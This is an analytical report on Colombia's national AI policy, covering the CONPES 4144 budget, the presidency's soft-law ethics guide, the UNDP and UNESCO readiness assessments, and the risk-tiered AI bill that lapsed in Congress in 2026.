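Despite the deadline, the government received more than 1,000 written comments and proposals on the draft, according to BNamericas' *Colombia releases AI policy to boost 'ethical' use of the technology*. That is almost four times the number received on the Ethical Framework, although one organisation can submit dozens of comments and the two governments may have counted them differently. The response suggests that the deadline did not shut people out altogether, but it does not answer the signatories' main point that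 organisations needed time to agree on well-founded comments. The council's summary of participation does not mention the written comments or the request for more time.

The signatories had said that several subjects needed a fuller debate, including the use of personal data to feed AI systems, the effect on human rights when public bodies use AI, and regional and gender gaps. The approved policy has lines of action on privacy and on equity and inclusion, which partly overlap with these subjects. The DNP may already have planned those measures, so the overlap is not evidence that the comments changed the policy.

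Some of the debate later moved to Congress. The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a working group from several sectors, sent Congress a joint submission on an AI bill.

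## What the Petro government kept and changed

### The gap after CONPES 3975

After CONPES 3975 ended in December 2022, Petro's government relied on weaker or more general instruments until CONPES 4144 was approved in February 2025. The National Development Plan for 2022–2026, which Congress passed as Law 2294 of 2023, promotes digital technology to make the state more efficient and strengthen the IT industry. The National Digital Strategy for 2023–2026 made the use and "democratisation" of AI one of its main areas.

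In 2023 the presidency, the DNP and the technology, science and foreign ministries also set up an informal group to coordinate their work on AI. In 2025 CONPES acknowledged that Colombia still had no formal framework for governing AI.

The science ministry's roadmap of February 2024 came closest to addressing the earlier criticism. In it, the ministry called for effective governance structures, ethical audits, new standards to reinforce existing ones, and a role for different groups in policy decisions. But one ministry's roadmap does not bind the others, which is presumably why the science ministry wanted a new CONPES document.

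The Ethical Framework was not formally repealed, but in practice a guide from the presidency replaced it. None of the requests at the end of CONPES 4144 repeals or updates the framework. Instead, the council asked for new ethics rules for national public bodies, and the presidency later wrote that guide for the same audience, with its own principles.

### What CONPES 4144 pays for

The general objective of CONPES 4144 is to build the capacity to research, develop, adopt and use AI ethically and sustainably, in order to drive Colombia's social and economic transformation by 2030. Its 106 actions fall into six strands and should cost 479,273 million pesos, about US$116 million at the time.

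| Strand | Cost (million pesos) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 634 | 0.1% |
| Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.3% |
| Research, development and innovation | 11,160 | 2.3% |
| Skills and digital talent | 18,522 | 3.9% |
| Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.6% |
| Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.8% |

The ethics strand has 6 actions and the risk strand has 21. Together they make up a quarter of the plan's actions but receive less than 2 per cent of the money, partly because rules are cheaper to produce than computing centres. But checking whether agencies follow the rules is not cheap. The whole ethics budget comes to less than two million pesos (about 430 dollars) over six years for each of the 355 automated systems that public bodies were running or testing.

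The budget is almost four times that of CONPES 3975, but neither budget covers only AI. The 2019 figure covered the whole plan for digitising the economy and the state. The largest strand of the new policy includes general telecommunications work, such as a half-yearly bulletin on the use of the radio spectrum and a guide to permits for building networks in ecologically important areas. Under both policies, the public bodies had to fund the work from their own budgets.

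| | CONPES 3975 | CONPES 4144 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Social and economic value through digital transformation | Capacity for ethical and sustainable AI, for social and economic transformation |
| Period | November 2019 to December 2022 | February 2025 to December 2030 |
| AI actions | 21, including one on other digital technologies | 106 |
| Risk | Mainly the labour market | A separate strand, from security to mental health |
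| Rights | Left mostly to the Ethical Framework | Actions on privacy, excluded groups and gender-based violence |
| Governance | International council of experts | National council, and a governance model with a legal instrument |
| Monitoring | Seven half-yearly reports | Half-yearly reports to December 2030 |

The number of new reports is uncertain, because the council announced eight but printed a calendar with twelve.

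#### New and repeated commitments

As in 2019, the council asked for ethical guidance for public bodies, a council of experts and a study of how digital technology affects jobs. The labour ministry's original study was due in December 2020, and the new one is due in 2026. The new plan adds a strategy to protect workers whose tasks AI automates, including by retraining them.

Most of the new commitments are in the risk strand. They include guidelines on AI's energy use, a review of studies on AI and mental health, four actions on intellectual property, and a campaign against gender-based violence that uses AI, such as deepfakes. The interior ministry is to design measures to prevent harm to ethnic groups, LGBTIQ+ people and historically excluded groups.

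From 2026, the data protection authority must also publish a yearly report on AI's possible effects on privacy, drawing on the security incidents that organisations report to the national register of databases. The report may therefore reveal leaks of personal data, but it would probably miss cases where a system wrongly refuses someone a subsidy without any breach of security.

One line of action in CONPES 4144 is meant to develop ways to check compliance with ethical principles, but none of its three actions specifically requires anyone to inspect a system. They produce rules or guidelines for public bodies, recommendations for private ones, and a strategy for involving local governments between 2028 and 2030. The governance model is more promising because it must include ways to monitor the policy's ethical impact and its effect on fundamental rights, a requirement with no equivalent in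 CONPES 3975.

The new plan also repeats a timing problem. The health ministry could start building AI systems to analyse health data and distribute medicines in 2025, the same year the presidency was to draw up the ethics rules. The presidency must also work with civil society, companies and universities to prepare guidelines on safe and responsible use, but that work does not begin until 2027 and may take until 2030.

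### The promises due in 2025

Four measures due by the end of 2025 addressed the earlier criticism most directly: a governance model backed by a legal instrument, a national council of AI experts, ethics rules for national public bodies, and recommendations for private organisations.

The government very probably missed the deadline for creating the council of experts. A draft resolution by Minciencias (2024), the science ministry, would have created it in September 2024, five months before CONPES 4144. But the presidency's ethics guide, published in late 2025 at the earliest, still recommends that Colombia establish a national advisory council on AI. The government had also included such a council in its AI bill, which failed.

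The presidency was responsible for the governance model. The AI bill would have created an authority to supervise AI, but Congress never passed it, so it did not fulfil the promise of a legal instrument. It is unclear whether the presidency formalised the model another way, or whether the science ministry issued its recommendations for companies, universities and private research centres.

The government did produce the ethics guidance for public bodies. The guide, by the Presidencia de la República, is hard to date, but it refers to UNESCO's final report on Colombia, from October 2025. The guide may have appeared just before the deadline or after it.

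#### The legal force of the ethics guide

The guide is soft law, like the framework before it. The presidency calls it an "indispensable step" towards binding regulation, which implies that it is not binding. In it, the presidency sets out a minimum set of principles and urges agencies to add their own. This still satisfies CONPES 4144, in which the council asked for rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice, and so allowed the presidency to choose the weakest option.

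The presidency uses the word "obligatory" for some measures, as Guío had in 2020, but only in recommending what Colombia should require. It wants a compulsory public register of AI systems and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk ones. Muñoz and his co-authors had promoted the idea of a register in 2021. Agencies have legal duties on matters the guide covers, but these come from the data protection law, the CoronApp judgment and the joint directive of September 2025.

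The guide is stronger in substance than Guío's draft. The presidency states that human rights and dignity must prevail over efficiency and economic growth, which directly addresses the criticism that innovation came first. The guide also deals with discrimination more precisely and recommends practical records, such as a log of each model version and the data used to train it.

Guío had insisted on the confusion matrix and the F1 score, but the presidency lists several measures that compare groups directly. One is parity of false positives, which means a system wrongly flags honest people at the same rate in each group. The agency in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged women three times as often as men, would fail this test.

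Another measure is parity of positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really belong in the category:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

An agency often cannot satisfy every measure at once. Suppose it corrects its model, which now catches 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest applicants among both women and men. If 1,000 honest and 100 dishonest women apply, the model flags 120 women, of whom 80 are dishonest, a PPV of 67 per cent. If 1,000 honest and 300 dishonest men apply, it flags 280 men, of whom 240 are dishonest, a PPV of 86 per cent. The error rates are equal, yet a flagged woman is more likely to be honest than a flagged man. The presidency recommends that agencies explain and justify their choice of measure in a written statement, which citizens could at least dispute.

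The guide's acknowledgements mention comments only from government bodies. If civil society and companies had no chance to comment, the presidency consulted less widely on the guide than it had on the Ethical Framework in 2020.

### The UNDP and UNESCO assessments

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) assessed Colombia's readiness for AI in 2024, with support from the science ministry. It scored the country 3.4 out of 5, according to the presidency's summary. Colombia did well on responsibility and inclusiveness, and less well on technical skills, computing infrastructure, equal access and coordination between institutions. The assessment predates CONPES 4144, so it describes the starting point for the new policy. The good mark for responsibility is surprising given what the council admitted about verification a few months later.

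UNESCO's more recent and more critical assessment was based on public documents and interviews with officials in fields such as science, labour, education and statistics. According to the presidency's summary, UNESCO found an urgent need for new rules, including a revision of the 2012 data protection law and guidelines for classifying and supervising AI risks in each sector. UNESCO also recommended a high-level committee of experts, spaces for dialogue between sectors, indicators of whether organisations were adopting AI ethically, and more checks on synthetic content.

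UNESCO prepared the assessment jointly with the Colombian government. *Colombia* (2025) credits the presidency's digital transformation group, which also wrote the ethics guide, with coordinating the collection of information. The government's involvement makes the findings less independent but also harder for it to dismiss. Eight months after the council approved CONPES 4144, the assessment found that Colombia still needed binding rules.

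### The AI bill

Petro's government went further than Duque's by trying to put duties into law. In 2025 the science and technology ministries filed bill 043 in the Senate, which became bill 324 in the House. It merged more than thirteen proposals and sorted AI systems by the harm they could do, as the European Union's AI Act does. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* (2026) compares the scheme to a traffic light:

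- **Red:** The bill banned systems that covertly manipulate people or score citizens' behaviour. Police could use live facial recognition in public only with a judge's permission and in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person.
- **Amber:** Systems for hiring, state subsidies, predicting reoffending and criminal investigations would face strict supervision.
- **Green:** Most other systems, such as translators and customer service chatbots, would mainly have to disclose that they used AI.

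The science ministry would have led the new supervisory authority. The bill also provided for regulatory sandboxes and civil and criminal liability. It covered much of what critics of the Ethical Framework had wanted, since an agency that used AI to award subsidies would have had legal duties and a supervisor to enforce them.

#### The working group's submission

The bill received a detailed public review from the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial, a working group that the Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado had run since October 2023. More than 500 people had attended its twelve sessions, among them officials, business representatives, trade unionists, academics and members of civil society organisations. The group submitted its proposals to Congress on 26 March 2026 in its *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026).

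The submission came out of an online session on 29 October 2025. Participants discussed the bill for about an hour and a half in eight groups, mostly divided by chapter. The organisers then recorded which sector each proposal came from, whether a group had agreed on it and where people disagreed. The record came from two universities rather than the government, but it is the kind that Camacho Gutiérrez had looked for and not found in the consultation on the Ethical Framework.

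Participants suggested additions on gender equality, mental health, elections and disability. They disagreed about quotas that would reserve a share of work for humans. The submission also raised the need for a statutory law, which the constitution requires for regulating fundamental rights. Such a law needs an absolute majority and Constitutional Court review before it takes effect, which would have made the bill harder to pass.

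The method had limits. Of the 135 people connected at the start of the October session, only 35 remained at the end. Participants discussed the ministries' original text because the legislators in charge of the bill had not yet published their amended version. The organisers added a comparison of that version with the group's proposals, but the submission arrived months too late to influence the amended text.

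#### Why the bill failed

Petro sent Congress an urgency message for the bill in September 2025, which should have sped it up. A joint group from the two chambers met at least three times, and in December a senator from Petro's coalition reported consensus. But the bill lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, the day before the legislative year ended. Another general AI bill, number 442 of 2025, had lapsed about a year earlier.

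The technology sector's trade association had asked Congress to shelve the bill, according to *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* by Lozano (2026), who also wrote Revista Raya's article. The association argued that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies were small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of those used AI. These figures support the fear that regulation could discourage firms from starting to use AI. But they also mean that the bill would have placed immediate duties on very few small firms, and its lightest tier required little more than disclosure.

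The Petro government shares the blame, since it filed its AI bill only after about three years in office. By March 2026 the bill was one of 28 in Congress that dealt with AI.

In September 2026 Camilo Andrés García, a digital journalist, published an investigation of a Facebook page that had posted 1,146 videos of AI-generated people, with 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, and all fifty favoured his government. García did not identify who ran the page or link it to the government or the campaign. Facebook already labelled the videos as AI content, but García found comments from users who believed they were real. Without the delay, the bill's ban on covert manipulation might have applied to the videos, but its basic duty to disclose AI would have added little.

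### Since August 2026

Petro's party introduced a new bill before De la Espriella took office in August. Bill 025 of 2026, now before the House, largely repeats the text that lapsed, according to a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). The changes include new principles on using local knowledge and on free competition. Congress has to start the debates over. Senator John Amaya Rodríguez has introduced a separate bill. Lozano objects that neither bill is based on a serious study of who will lose their job to AI.

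Bill 025 requires risk and impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could significantly affect fundamental rights, with penalties for noncompliance. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs rules but argues that it lacks the institutions, expertise and enforcement capacity to apply them. The tiny ethics budget in CONPES 4144 supports that view, as does the EU's postponement of its own rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. But a lack of capacity is also a reason to fund a supervisor, and voluntary guidance had not produced one since 2021.

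Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a partner in a law firm, told Semana that he expected the new government not to support the bill's current text, because such regulation could harm the sector.

De la Espriella's plans for CONPES 4144 are even less clear. The policy runs to 2030, but he and his ministers now form the council that can amend or replace it. The progress report for the second half of 2026 will be the first to cover their time in office.
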